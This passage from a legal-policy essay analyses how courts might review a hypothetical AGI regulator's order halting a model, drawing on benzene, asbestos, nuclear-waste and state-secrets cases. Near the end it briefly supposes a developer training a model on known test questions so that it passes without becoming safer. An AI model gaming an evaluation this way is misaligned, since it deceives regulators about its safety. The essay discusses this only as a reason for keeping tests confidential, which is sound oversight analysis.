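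The judge cannot determine from existing data which row is right. The benzene studies could compare hundreds of exposed workers with everybody else and count the extra leukaemias, but there have been no AI catastrophes of this kind to count. That record is weak evidence of safety. If something has never happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can usually say with 95 percent confidence only that its chance is below about 3/*n*. After 100 releases of powerful models without a catastrophe, the limit is about 3 in 100, which leaves every row of the table possible. Ruling out even 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe releases. The earlier releases are not really comparable either, because the authority is worried about something this model can do that they could not.

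The other inputs are also disputable. If rival models have the same weakness, as Anthropic said in June 2026 of the weakness in its own model, then anyone who wants to exploit it can use those models instead, and the halt may remove only a tenth of the danger. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst case, that would cut the benefit from $1 billion to $100 million, well below the cost. The authority might reply that the worst case is much worse than 100,000 deaths. If it could kill all 340 million Americans, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion, and a chance of 1 in 5 million would be enough to justify the halt.

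A judge should be wary of that last argument. Almost nobody can prove that a powerful model has less than a 1 in 5 million chance of ending in disaster, so the same calculation would support halting every such model, and probably many other technologies. It is a stronger version of the "trump card" that the asbestos ruling warned against. The danger may still be real, but the authority needs evidence about this model that does not apply equally to all the others.

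### What could replace a frequency

Test results are the most natural substitute. The authority could have people without training in biology attempt the difficult steps of making a dangerous virus, some with the model and some with only a search engine, and measure how much further the first group got. The result would establish a fact about the model, though not a probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows how many people would try. *State Farm* leaves the agency largely free to judge how well a test reflects conditions outside the laboratory. The authority would still have to explain why it thinks the result carries over, and why other models do not already give the same help.

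The authority could also leave a safety margin by setting its limit well below the level of ability at which experts expect real harm. Stevens similarly allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions, and he pointed out that an agency can keep monitoring below the limit and lower it if those assumptions turn out to be wrong. An AGI authority could do the same by requiring companies to report misuse of models it had allowed.

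A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. The authority could publish low, middle and high estimates, together with the chance at which the halt breaks even. In the example, it would then only need to persuade a judge that the evidence reasonably supports a chance above 1 in 2,000, which is easier than defending 1 in 700. The White House budget office has long recommended break-even analysis to agencies that cannot measure a benefit. The method works badly if the experts' estimates are spread over all four rows of the table. The authority would then have to explain which experts it believes and why, though courts generally defer most on such questions. In *Baltimore Gas*, a 1983 nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court applied that deference to predictions at the frontiers of science.

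Congress could do most by writing precaution into the statute, telling the authority to weigh a harm's severity as well as its likelihood and to act before the evidence is conclusive. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld limits on lead in petrol under a law about emissions that "will endanger" public health. It reasoned that a threat can endanger people before any harm is proven, and that the more severe the potential harm, the less likely it has to be. European courts have gone further in accepting precaution as a legal principle.

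It could also shift the burden of proof. Stevens noted that for some toxic substances Congress had made the party opposing the rule prove that the substance was safe. Under a licensing law of that kind, missing data would count against the developer, whereas in the example order they count against the authority. But no developer could prove a risk of less than 1 in 100,000 either, so the statute would have to say what evidence is enough, such as passing a specified set of tests. Otherwise the authority could refuse any licence, and a court would have very little to review.

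### Does review slow agencies down?

Law professors use the term ossification for the suspected effect of hard look review, in which agencies spend years preparing each rule for lawsuits or stop writing rules. The asbestos case is the usual example. In the decades after the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the EPA did not try again to use the same power to ban a chemical already on the market, according to Rothschild (2024). Congress rewrote the law in 2016, removing the "least burdensome" requirement and telling the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The agency banned the last type of asbestos still in commercial use in 2024, 33 years after it lost in court.

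It is unclear how much of this was the judges' fault. Rothschild describes a long dispute over why the ban failed, in which some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the act's cost-benefit requirement. The act also required the Fifth Circuit to apply a stricter test of evidence than the APA's usual one. And the judges had sent the rule back for more work, which the EPA could have done.

Broader studies disagree about whether judicial review impedes rulemaking. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that court defeats in the 1970s helped push NHTSA away from writing standards for new cars and toward recalling defective ones, which was easier to defend but did less for safety. Jason and Susan Yackee examined the volume and speed of federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found mixed and fairly weak evidence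 of a serious or widespread slowdown. Both could be right, because counts of finished rules include many routine ones and leave out the ambitious ones that agencies never attempted.

The delay also has to be weighed against the errors that review may prevent by forcing agencies to work more carefully. Some of the delayed rules are rollbacks. In *State Farm*, the agency had to reconsider its attempt to remove a safety requirement.

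Even a modest delay matters more with AI, because a testing threshold that takes three years to write may cover models that nobody uses any more. The authority would therefore be tempted to skip general rules and issue individual halts instead, as NHTSA did with recalls. But courts give more weight to a definition that the authority has published in advance, and companies need to know what it expects of them. Congress could shorten the process by letting the authority update its tests through a brief procedure, within limits it had already defended in a full rule. If both rules and halts seem too risky to defend in court, the authority can still settle with each company in private, as Commerce did with Anthropic, but then nobody outside the negotiation sees its reasoning.

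## Nuclear safety decisions in court, from Vermont Yankee to Yucca Mountain

American courts have reviewed nuclear safety decisions since the early 1960s, the longest record of how judges handle a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, licenses reactors and waste storage sites much as an AGI authority might license models. Its staff study an application, a committee of outside experts comments on it, and a licensing board holds a hearing that opponents can ask to join. The losing party can usually go straight to a federal appeals court, often the D.C. Circuit. Most of the leading cases concern nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for so long that nobody can test a plan for storing it.

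### Judges may not add procedures

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Vermont Yankee, a power company, could run its new reactor in Vernon, Vermont. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, wanted the hearing to cover the reactor's radioactive waste, but the licensing board refused. The commission then decided to settle the question for all reactors at once, with a table of numbers that boards would add to each plant's environmental costs. It held a two-day hearing on the table and took written comments from more than 40 people and organizations, but it did not let opponents cross-examine its experts.

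The D.C. Circuit threw out the part of the table on waste, mainly because it considered this procedure inadequate. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). Justice Rehnquist wrote that the APA generally sets the most procedure judges may demand when an agency makes a rule. He reasoned that if judges could demand whatever procedure seemed best to them, nobody could predict what they would require, and agencies would hold something like a full trial every time to be safe. He also doubted that more procedure automatically produces better evidence.

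A companion case concerned two planned reactors in Midland, Michigan. Opponents had filed 119 environmental objections, stayed away from the later hearings, and then complained that the commission had not considered energy conservation as an alternative. Rehnquist noted that few officials took conservation seriously before the oil shortages of 1973, more than a year after the hearings ended, and judged the decision on the information available at the time. The D.C. Circuit had also objected that an expert report mentioned "other problems" without explaining them in terms the public could understand. Rehnquist wrote that undoing years of review for that reason "borders on the Kafkaesque".

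The Supreme Court sent the question of whether the evidence supported the waste table back to the D.C. Circuit. Rehnquist also allowed for rare exceptions, such as cases where the Constitution requires more procedure. Because the example order singles out one company, that company could still argue that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitled it to a hearing. It could not ask a judge to require an independent review panel just because AI is complicated.

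### Predictions at the frontiers of science

The waste table returned to the Supreme Court five years later. By then the NRC had issued three versions, all of which assumed that nothing would leak from a sealed permanent underground repository. No such repository existed. The NRC admitted that water might get in because of a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, and carry radioactive material out. It thought this unlikely because it expected to bury the waste in a thick bed of salt, which tends to close up cracks. It called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable".

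The D.C. Circuit ruled that the NRC had to let this uncertainty influence decisions on individual reactors. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 8–0, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor stressed that the table had a limited purpose and would not be used to choose a site or a method of burial. The NRC had also offset its optimism about the sealed repository by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before sealing. She added that the agency was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

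Lawyers often quote those words, but the NRDC had not disputed the NRC's forecast that safe burial was more likely than not. It objected to keeping the remaining doubt out of individual hearings, so the justices did not have to choose between rival forecasts. They did check that the NRC had identified the main uncertainties, published them and explained why these should not change any licensing decision.

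The dispute over one table had lasted more than ten years, and this was the second time the Supreme Court had reversed the D.C. Circuit over it, as McChesney (1983) noted in *Vermont Yankee Revisited*. Another law review article from the period, *Environmental Decisionmaking*, criticized special deference at the frontiers of science, arguing that decisions about how much proof to require mix technical judgments with ethical choices. The objection has some force here, because entering zero in the table, when the NRC could have entered a small number or a range, was partly a choice about who should bear the risk of a mistake. The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from power plants.

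### When cost counts

Nuclear regulators use "backfitting" to mean ordering changes to a plant that already has a licence. An AGI authority would do much the same if it ordered a company to add safeguards to a model already on the market.

The NRC's original backfitting rule of 1970 had critics on both sides. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the rule had not required the NRC to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The head of the NRC's own reform task force thought needless changes had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule that generally required the benefits of a change to justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the law never allowed the agency to consider cost.

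In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what the Atomic Energy Act's standard of "adequate protection" of public health and safety requires. Once a plant meets that standard, the NRC may order further improvements and weigh their cost as strictly as it likes. The court struck down the rule under review because the NRC's explanation suggested that the agency would also consider cost when revising its idea of adequate protection. The NRC rewrote the rule to make the distinction clear, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

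The judges treated this as a pure question of statutory meaning and did not defer to the NRC, 37 years before *Loper Bright*. But they did not say how safe a reactor must be. Because the NRC decides which measures adequate protection requires, it also has considerable influence over when cost matters.

The statute in the example order forbids "an unreasonable risk", so the company would cite the asbestos ruling on costs and benefits. The government might reply that the NRC uses "undue risk" and "adequate protection" interchangeably, and that cost is irrelevant under that standard. This reply is fairly weak because "undue risk" is the NRC's own shorthand and does not appear in the section the judges interpreted. Congress could settle the matter by using "adequate protection" in the statute. The authority could then ignore the $500 million cost of a halt, though it would still need evidence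 that the model fell below adequate protection.

### The 10,000-year standard

In 1987 Congress named Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only candidate for a national nuclear waste repository. The Energy Department would design and run it, the EPA would set the radiation limits, and the NRC would decide whether to license it. A 1992 statute required the EPA's limits to be "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences.

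The Academy based its advice on the peak dose, the highest yearly dose of radiation that somebody living near the repository would receive. Metal containers at first keep buried waste away from people, but over thousands of years they corrode and water carries radioactive material toward wells. The yearly dose rises, then eventually falls as the material decays or disperses. In 1995 the Academy reported that people near Yucca Mountain might not face the peak until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, and it thought the geology was stable enough to support predictions for about a million years. It therefore recommended judging the repository at the time of greatest risk, and found "no scientific basis" for ending the assessment at 10,000 years.

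The EPA ended its dose limit at 10,000 years anyway. Radiation standards typically limit the dose a person receives, not the amount of radioactive material that escapes, as the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* explains. The EPA's 2001 rule allowed 15 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living about 18 kilometres away. (Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) For the period after 10,000 years, the Energy Department only had to calculate and report the peak dose. A design could have passed even if it would expose that person to 5 millirem in year 10,000 and 500 millirem in year 200,000. The EPA argued that forecasts over longer periods were too uncertain for regulation, and that other American programmes and many foreign ones also used 10,000 years.

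In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year limit. It applied *Chevron* and accepted that "based upon and consistent with" was ambiguous, but found that no reasonable reading allowed a standard the Academy had expressly rejected. The EPA would presumably lose today as well, since *Loper Bright* gives agencies less deference than *Chevron* did.

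The court only had to compare the EPA's rule with the Academy's report, so it did not need to decide whether anyone can forecast a repository's behaviour for a million years. The judges added that this might have been "a very different case" if the EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted for policy concerns the Academy had not considered.

The same judges deferred heavily to the EPA on technical questions. They accepted its surprising claim that a person living closer to the waste would probably receive less radiation than one 18 kilometres away. The water table near the mountain is so deep that farmers could not afford to irrigate from it, so people there would drink contaminated water but not eat food grown with it. The judges also rejected the nuclear industry trade association's complaint that the EPA's separate limit on groundwater contamination was unnecessary.

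In the EPA's favor, the Academy itself had said that choosing a time period has "policy aspects". In High Country News' *Court says Yucca Mountain design unsafe*, Kevin Crowley, who directed the Academy's work on radioactive waste, also called the 10,000-year limit a "policy" decision, because regulating for longer costs more. The judges answered that Congress had made the Academy's advice binding and that only Congress could release the EPA from it. Four years later, the EPA (2008) issued amended standards that kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem from then until a million years after burial.

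### Waste with nowhere to go

President Obama opposed the Yucca Mountain project, which made it likely that waste would stay at reactors for decades. When the NRC licensed a reactor, it relied on a general finding, updated in 2010, that a repository would be available "when necessary". It had also found that plants could store their waste safely for at least 60 years after their licences expired. Several states, a Native American tribe living beside a nuclear plant and environmental groups challenged both findings.

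In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the NRC had not studied what would happen if no repository ever opened. The NRC had also concluded that fires in the pools where plants cool spent fuel were very unlikely, without examining how much damage a fire would do. The judges held that environmental law requires an agency to consider both the chance of an accident and its consequences, unless the chance is effectively zero.

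The judges did not find that fires were likely or the pools unsafe. Their ruling can be reconciled with *Baltimore Gas*, because in that case NRC staff had modelled how contaminated water would spread if the repository failed, and the justices could defer to that estimate of the consequences. In 2012 the NRC had no such estimate for a fire. It stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it did the missing analysis, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in 2016. An AGI authority could make the same mistake by approving a model because misuse seems unlikely, without estimating how many people the misuse could kill.

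### The review the NRC abandoned

The Energy Department applied for a Yucca Mountain licence in June 2008. By statute the NRC "shall consider" the application and "shall issue a final decision" within three years, or four if it explains the delay. In October 2010 the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, ordered staff to end their review. South Carolina and Washington, which were storing waste because the country had no repository, joined local petitioners in seeking a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty.

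In August 2012 the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold so that Congress could clarify what it wanted, but Congress did not change the law. In 2013 the court decided *In re Aiken County*, ordering the NRC by two votes to one to resume its Yucca Mountain review. The NRC had argued that it lacked the money to finish, that Congress would probably not provide more, and that recent budgets showed Congress wanted the project to end. Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh replied that Congress often pays for long projects in stages and that low funding does not repeal a statute. The NRC still had at least $11.1 million for the review, so it had to continue. In his view, a president or agency may decline to carry out a statutory duty if there is no money for it or the president considers it unconstitutional, but not because of a disagreement over policy.

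In a part of the opinion that no other judge joined, Kavanaugh wrote that the NRC could not rely on the usual discretion not to enforce a law, because that discretion covers action against private parties, not duties the law places on the government itself. By this reasoning, a court could order an AGI authority to rule on a licence application by a statutory deadline, even if it could not make the authority punish a developer.

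Judge Raymond Randolph agreed with the order and blamed Jaczko for a "systematic campaign of noncompliance". Jaczko had told staff to remove key findings from their reports and had ignored his fellow commissioners, all four of whom wrote a letter complaining about him. He resigned before the ruling. The law at the time treated the NRC as insulated from presidential control, but the agency still did not carry out its statutory duty. Kavanaugh wrote that such duties bind independent agencies at least as much as those under the president. He also cited an earlier opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, who thought an agency's freedom from "ballot-box control" made judicial review more important.

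Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the order would achieve nothing. He predicted that the NRC would spend part of its money "unpacking its boxes, and the remainder packing them up again". The agency had already dismantled the computer system it needed and reassigned the staff. It had requested $99.1 million for one year of the review. A hearing was still to come on 288 disputed points, with more than 100 expert witnesses for the first phase.

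The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case that October, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *In re Aiken County* records. NRC staff then used the money to finish their safety evaluation by January 2015. They found that the design met most of the agency's requirements but recommended against authorizing construction because the Energy Department lacked the necessary land and water rights. The order achieved more than Garland expected, but Congress did not fund the hearings that had to follow, and the NRC has never ruled on the application.

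### Who may challenge a licence

With no repository available, private companies offered to store spent fuel temporarily. In 2021 the NRC granted Interim Storage Partners a renewable 40-year licence for a site in West Texas. Texas and Fasken, a local landowning business, sued, arguing that federal law does not allow private storage away from reactors. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Fifth Circuit let them sue because they claimed the agency had no power to act at all, and then ruled in their favour.

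The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 without deciding whether the licence was lawful. Under the statute, only a party to the agency's licensing proceeding can ask a court to review the licensing decision. Texas had submitted comments but had not asked to join, and the NRC had refused Fasken's request to do so. In a dissent quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025), Justice Gorsuch called the licensing decision "unlawful" and thought both challengers were entitled to review. The law firm Pillsbury reads the majority opinion as "a convincing roadmap" for defending the NRC's power in a later case. Stohr and Tillman (2025) reported in *Justices Back Temporary Texas Nuclear Waste Storage Site* that the ruling also appeared to help a planned storage site in New Mexico, because one of the same businesses had challenged it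 by the same legal route.

Under a statute like this, the agency controls who joins its hearing and therefore influences who can sue afterwards. A person it turns away can ask a court to review the refusal, as Fasken did without success, but the dispute is then about admission to the hearing, not the danger. If Congress copied this design for AI, it could limit the problem by giving states, and perhaps operators of hospitals and power grids, an automatic right to become parties.

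### How far the record applies to AI

In these cases, agencies lost because they broke a statute or skipped an analysis the law required, never because judges preferred a different technical answer. These are famous cases, not a random sample, but the pattern makes sense because judges can compare two documents or enforce a deadline without knowing geology.

The rulings came slowly, however.

| Case | Who sued | Agency acted | Final ruling | Time taken |
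|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vermont Yankee* | Environmental groups | April 1974 | April 1978 | 4 years |
| *Baltimore Gas* | An environmental group and New York State | August 1979 | June 1983 | 3 years 10 months |
| *Union of Concerned Scientists* | A campaign group | September 1985 | August 1987 | 1 year 11 months |
| *Nuclear Energy Institute* | Nevada, environmental groups and the industry | June 2001 | July 2004 | 3 years 1 month |
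| *New York v. NRC* | States, a tribe and environmental groups | December 2010 | June 2012 | 1 year 6 months |
| *Aiken County* | States and local petitioners | October 2010 | August 2013 | 2 years 10 months |
| *NRC v. Texas* | Texas and a landowner | September 2021 | June 2025 | 3 years 9 months |

An AI developer may replace a model several times in three years, while the rock under Yucca Mountain hardly changes. Because judges are confined to the administrative record, they may rule on evidence about a model that has since been replaced, but in *Vermont Yankee* Rehnquist repeated a warning from 1944 that no proceeding would ever end if litigants could demand a new hearing whenever a new fact appeared. A court could therefore uphold a halt in 2030 because the 2027 tests supported it, even if the company had fixed the weakness in 2028. The company would do best to ask the authority to lift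 the halt and sue if it refused, since the refusal would have its own, more recent record. Congress could help by making every halt expire after, say, six months unless the authority tests the model again, but many halts would then expire before a court could rule on them.

AI also lacks an equivalent of the Academy's report. If Congress made a scientific panel's advice binding, judges could enforce it as they did in 2004. But the EPA issued its rule six years after the Academy reported, and six-year-old advice about AI would probably be useless. The panel would have to update its advice often, and the authority would need some freedom to depart from it when the evidence changed. The more freedom Congress gave the authority, the less a court could rely on comparing the authority's rule with the panel's advice.

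A new authority may not get as much deference as the NRC did. In *Baltimore Gas*, O'Connor pointed to the "sheer volume" of the proceedings and noted that the NRC had offset an optimistic assumption with a cautious one. The record behind the example order took one evening to compile. A judge would probably still accept the authority's reading of its own test results, but might be less willing to accept its forecast of how people would use the model.

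Most of the plaintiffs in the table wanted tighter control of nuclear power, or at least did not want the waste near them, so judges who deferred were usually upholding a decision to allow something. In AI, halted developers will bring most of the lawsuits, and the nuclear cases contain little evidence about how much deference a restriction would get. The best evidence is from 2004, when judges upheld a groundwater limit that the industry had challenged as too strict.

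## Classified evidence and the state secrets privilege

Some of the test results behind the example order are classified, so the company would have to challenge the halt without reading all the evidence for it. American courts handle secret evidence in two ways. Under the state secrets privilege, the government keeps evidence out of a lawsuit, and normally neither side can use it. In private review, the government shows the evidence to the judge but not to the other side, and the judge may rely on it.

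The authority would want private review when defending a halt, because its case would be much weaker without the test results. It would claim the privilege when others sought its documents. For example, a state might seek records because it suspects that the authority approved a model after a worrying test, or a halted company might seek proof that the White House ordered the halt as a punishment. Since *Slaughter*, the president controls the authority's leaders, and the executive branch already decides what to classify. A president could therefore order a halt and also decide how much of the reason to classify.

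### Evidence nobody may use

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber was testing secret electronic equipment over Georgia when an engine caught fire. The plane crashed and killed nine people, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge in private, so the judge treated the government's negligence as proven and awarded damages.

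In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that award and set out the procedure courts still use. The head of the department that holds the material must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret. If the circumstances already show that danger, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even alone in chambers. A plaintiff's strong need for the evidence is a reason to examine the claim more closely, but even the greatest need does not defeat a valid claim.

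Chief Justice Fred Vinson thought the circumstances were enough because the plane had been testing secret equipment while the country was rearming. The Air Force had also offered to let the widows question the surviving crew, which gave them another source of evidence. The widows settled for $170,000, 75 percent of the original award, according to the ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*.

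In 2000, one engineer's daughter obtained a declassified copy of the report. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the report described the negligence behind the crash and mentioned the secret equipment without detail. The families sued again, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the courts. A Third Circuit panel that included the future justice Samuel Alito rejected the claim in *Herring v. United States* (2005). It held that the Air Force could have meant to protect the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board. The report also named the squadron and disclosed that the mission needed a bomber able to fly above 20,000 feet. The judges thought nobody could now determine which details would have interested a Soviet spy.

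That is a fair answer to an accusation of fraud, which requires very strong proof, but not to the criticism of the Supreme Court's procedure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the justices could have had a judge examine the report privately. That judge could have released the pages about the engine and withheld the rest.

### Lawsuits that end without a ruling

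The privilege can end a lawsuit as well as exclude a document. Richard Horn, an American drug enforcement agent who had worked in Burma, accused two US officials of eavesdropping on him. According to the D.C. Circuit (2007), the trial judge dismissed his suit because Horn could not make a basic case without the secret material, the defendants could not defend themselves without it, and the subject of the suit was itself a state secret. The appeals court revived part of the case. Two years later the trial judge found that CIA lawyers had misled him about whether one of the officials was still under cover, and the government eventually paid Horn $3 million.

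Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that the CIA had held and abused him for months in 2004 after mistaking him for a terrorism suspect. In *El-Masri v. United States* (2007), the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his suit, even though newspapers had covered the story widely. The court reasoned that he would have to prove how the CIA ran secret operations, and that the defendants would need the same information to answer him. Kincaid's *El Masri v. Tenet* (2014) quotes the court as reserving dismissal for "a narrow category of disputes". In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found his account proven in his case against Macedonia, where local officers had seized him.

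The US Supreme Court ruled for the government in two state secrets cases in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to give Polish prosecutors testimony about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The prison's existence was widely known, but the US government had never confirmed it. The Court held that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation and might make foreign intelligence services less willing to cooperate. By the same logic, an AGI authority might refuse to confirm a model weakness that independent researchers had already described in public.

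In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had sent an informant into their community because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requires judges to examine certain surveillance records privately to decide whether the surveillance was lawful, and the Ninth Circuit held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because FISA does not mention the privilege. It left open when the government may use the privilege to end a case. If an AI statute merely allowed judges to read classified records in private, the government could probably still claim the privilege and withhold them. To prevent this, Congress would have to write that the privilege does not apply.

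If the authority claimed the privilege over the results that justify its halt, the judge would have to ask whether the rest of the record supported the order, and it probably would not. The government might argue instead that the whole case had to end, which would leave the halt in force. The company would have a good argument that its suit resembles a criminal prosecution, in which the government must either disclose material evidence or let the defendant go. Vinson distinguished prosecutions from suits like the widows' because he thought it unconscionable to prosecute someone while hiding evidence that might help them. The company is formally the plaintiff, but the government started the dispute by taking its product off the market. The comparison would be even closer if the company ignored the halt and the authority sued to enforce it.

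### Evidence only the judge sees

Judges have long accepted classified evidence in private when they review decisions such as listing a group as a terrorist organization. The main question for companies has been what the government must tell them.

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that screens foreign purchases, ordered work to stop. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects, citing national security, and Ralls never saw the evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision but not the procedure behind it. Due process entitled Ralls to notice, the unclassified evidence against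 it and a chance to rebut that evidence, but not to anything classified. The parties settled in 2015, and Ralls did not keep the wind farms.

The example order satisfies only part of this rule. The authority shared its conclusion and the unclassified results, but gave the company no chance to respond before the halt took effect. The authority would argue that the emergency justified hearing the company afterwards. *Ralls* does not entitle the company to see the classified results, which may matter most.

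A Ninth Circuit case, *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury Department* (2012), is more useful to a halted company. The Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets, partly because of classified evidence. The judges held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the material, though they found that the error had not changed the result. Several of the largest AI developers are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so a halted company would have a strong reason to sue there.

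The TikTok litigation suggests that judges prefer to avoid secret evidence. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government filed classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not read. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 on the public record alone, and so did the Supreme Court in January 2025. The justices relied on the amount of data TikTok collected from its roughly 170 million American users and on China's legal power to demand that data from ByteDance. Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, welcomed the decision not to consider the classified filings and wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

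Those judges could ignore the classified material because the public facts were enough. Congress had also passed the law after years of negotiation between the company and the government. In the example order, the most important facts come from one evening's tests, so a judge who set aside the classified results might have to cancel a justified halt.

### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has handled secret evidence since 1978. Its 11 members are ordinary federal judges whom the chief justice appoints for a term. They decide whether the government may wiretap or search suspected foreign agents, and they usually hear only from the government, because a target who knew about the wiretap or search could evade it.

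Critics have long called the FISA court a rubber stamp, and The Record reports that it has approved the overwhelming majority of applications. A former chief judge of the court rejected that description in March 2026, saying that its members often make agencies change their requests (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*).

The figures support either view, depending on whether they include drafts. The government first sends the court a draft application, and often revises or drops it after hearing the judges' objections. The court system's count includes these drafts, while the Justice Department counts only final applications. By the department's count, in 2025 the court approved surveillance in all 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance, and changed eight of the proposed orders.

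| Surveillance and search applications, including drafts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

By this count, the court changed or refused about 26 percent of the applications it decided in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. Some of the changes are small, since the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a new reporting requirement as a modification. An agency that expects questions will probably prepare better applications, which would raise the approval rate even if the judges were not lenient. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the high rate comes from careful agencies and how much from trusting judges.

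Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has had to appoint an outside adviser in cases that raise a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds this inappropriate. It made seven appointments of five people in 2024. The advisers can affect the outcome. ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reports that the court appointed an adviser in a case about a classified surveillance technique and then denied the FBI's application in a January 2025 opinion. But the adviser assists the judges and does not represent the target, who is not told of the case.

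The rulings can also stay secret, even when they criticize the government. On 17 March 2026 the court issued an opinion that describes serious abuses of Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, according to a letter to colleagues from Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator and longtime critic of surveillance. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, and it refused. As the Senate prepared to vote on Section 702, Wyden could explain the findings only in a classified letter. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline passed in September. The government was still withholding the opinion in late October, according to Laperruque (2026) in *Why is the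 Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*.

### Closed hearings in Britain

In British closed hearings, a special advocate represents the interests of the excluded party. Parliament first provided for special advocates in 1997, for deportation cases involving national security. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended their use to civil lawsuits, two years after the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not hold closed trials without Parliament's permission.

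In a closed hearing, the government shows its secret evidence to the judge and to a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who argues for the excluded party. The advocate can challenge the evidence and argue that some of it need not be secret. But after reading it, the advocate normally may not discuss the case with that party without permission. As a result, a party who could easily explain a suspicious phone call may never learn that the government is relying on it.

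In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered secret evidence against people under control orders, which could confine a terrorism suspect at home for much of the day. It held that the government could not rely on such evidence unless it revealed enough of the allegations for the suspect to give the special advocate effective instructions. British courts have not required this much disclosure in every kind of case, and in 2011 they rejected it for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance.

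*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) is the closest parallel to the case of an AI company ordered to halt. The Treasury had shut an Iranian bank out of the British financial system, and the government asked the UK Supreme Court to consider a secret part of the lower court's judgment. The justices reluctantly held a closed hearing, the first in the court's history. They found that the secret passages made no difference and ruled for the bank. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, warned other judges to be sceptical when the government says a closed hearing is necessary.

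### A test that is itself a secret

AI tests can produce evidence that should be kept secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The companies reported no immediate threat to the public, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had already rattled markets.

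If the authority had halted one of those models because of what it found, the best proof would be a working attack. Anyone who copied the attack from a court file could use it until banks and governments had replaced their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI know the results of their own tests, but in the example order the authority ran the test, so the company might not know what the testers had asked the model to do.

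The authority could often release a test's general type of task, the model's score and the scores of rival models. It would have better reasons to withhold the dangerous output, the method used to get past the safeguards, or intelligence about who might use it. It might also withhold the exact questions, because a company that knew them could train the model to pass without making it safer.

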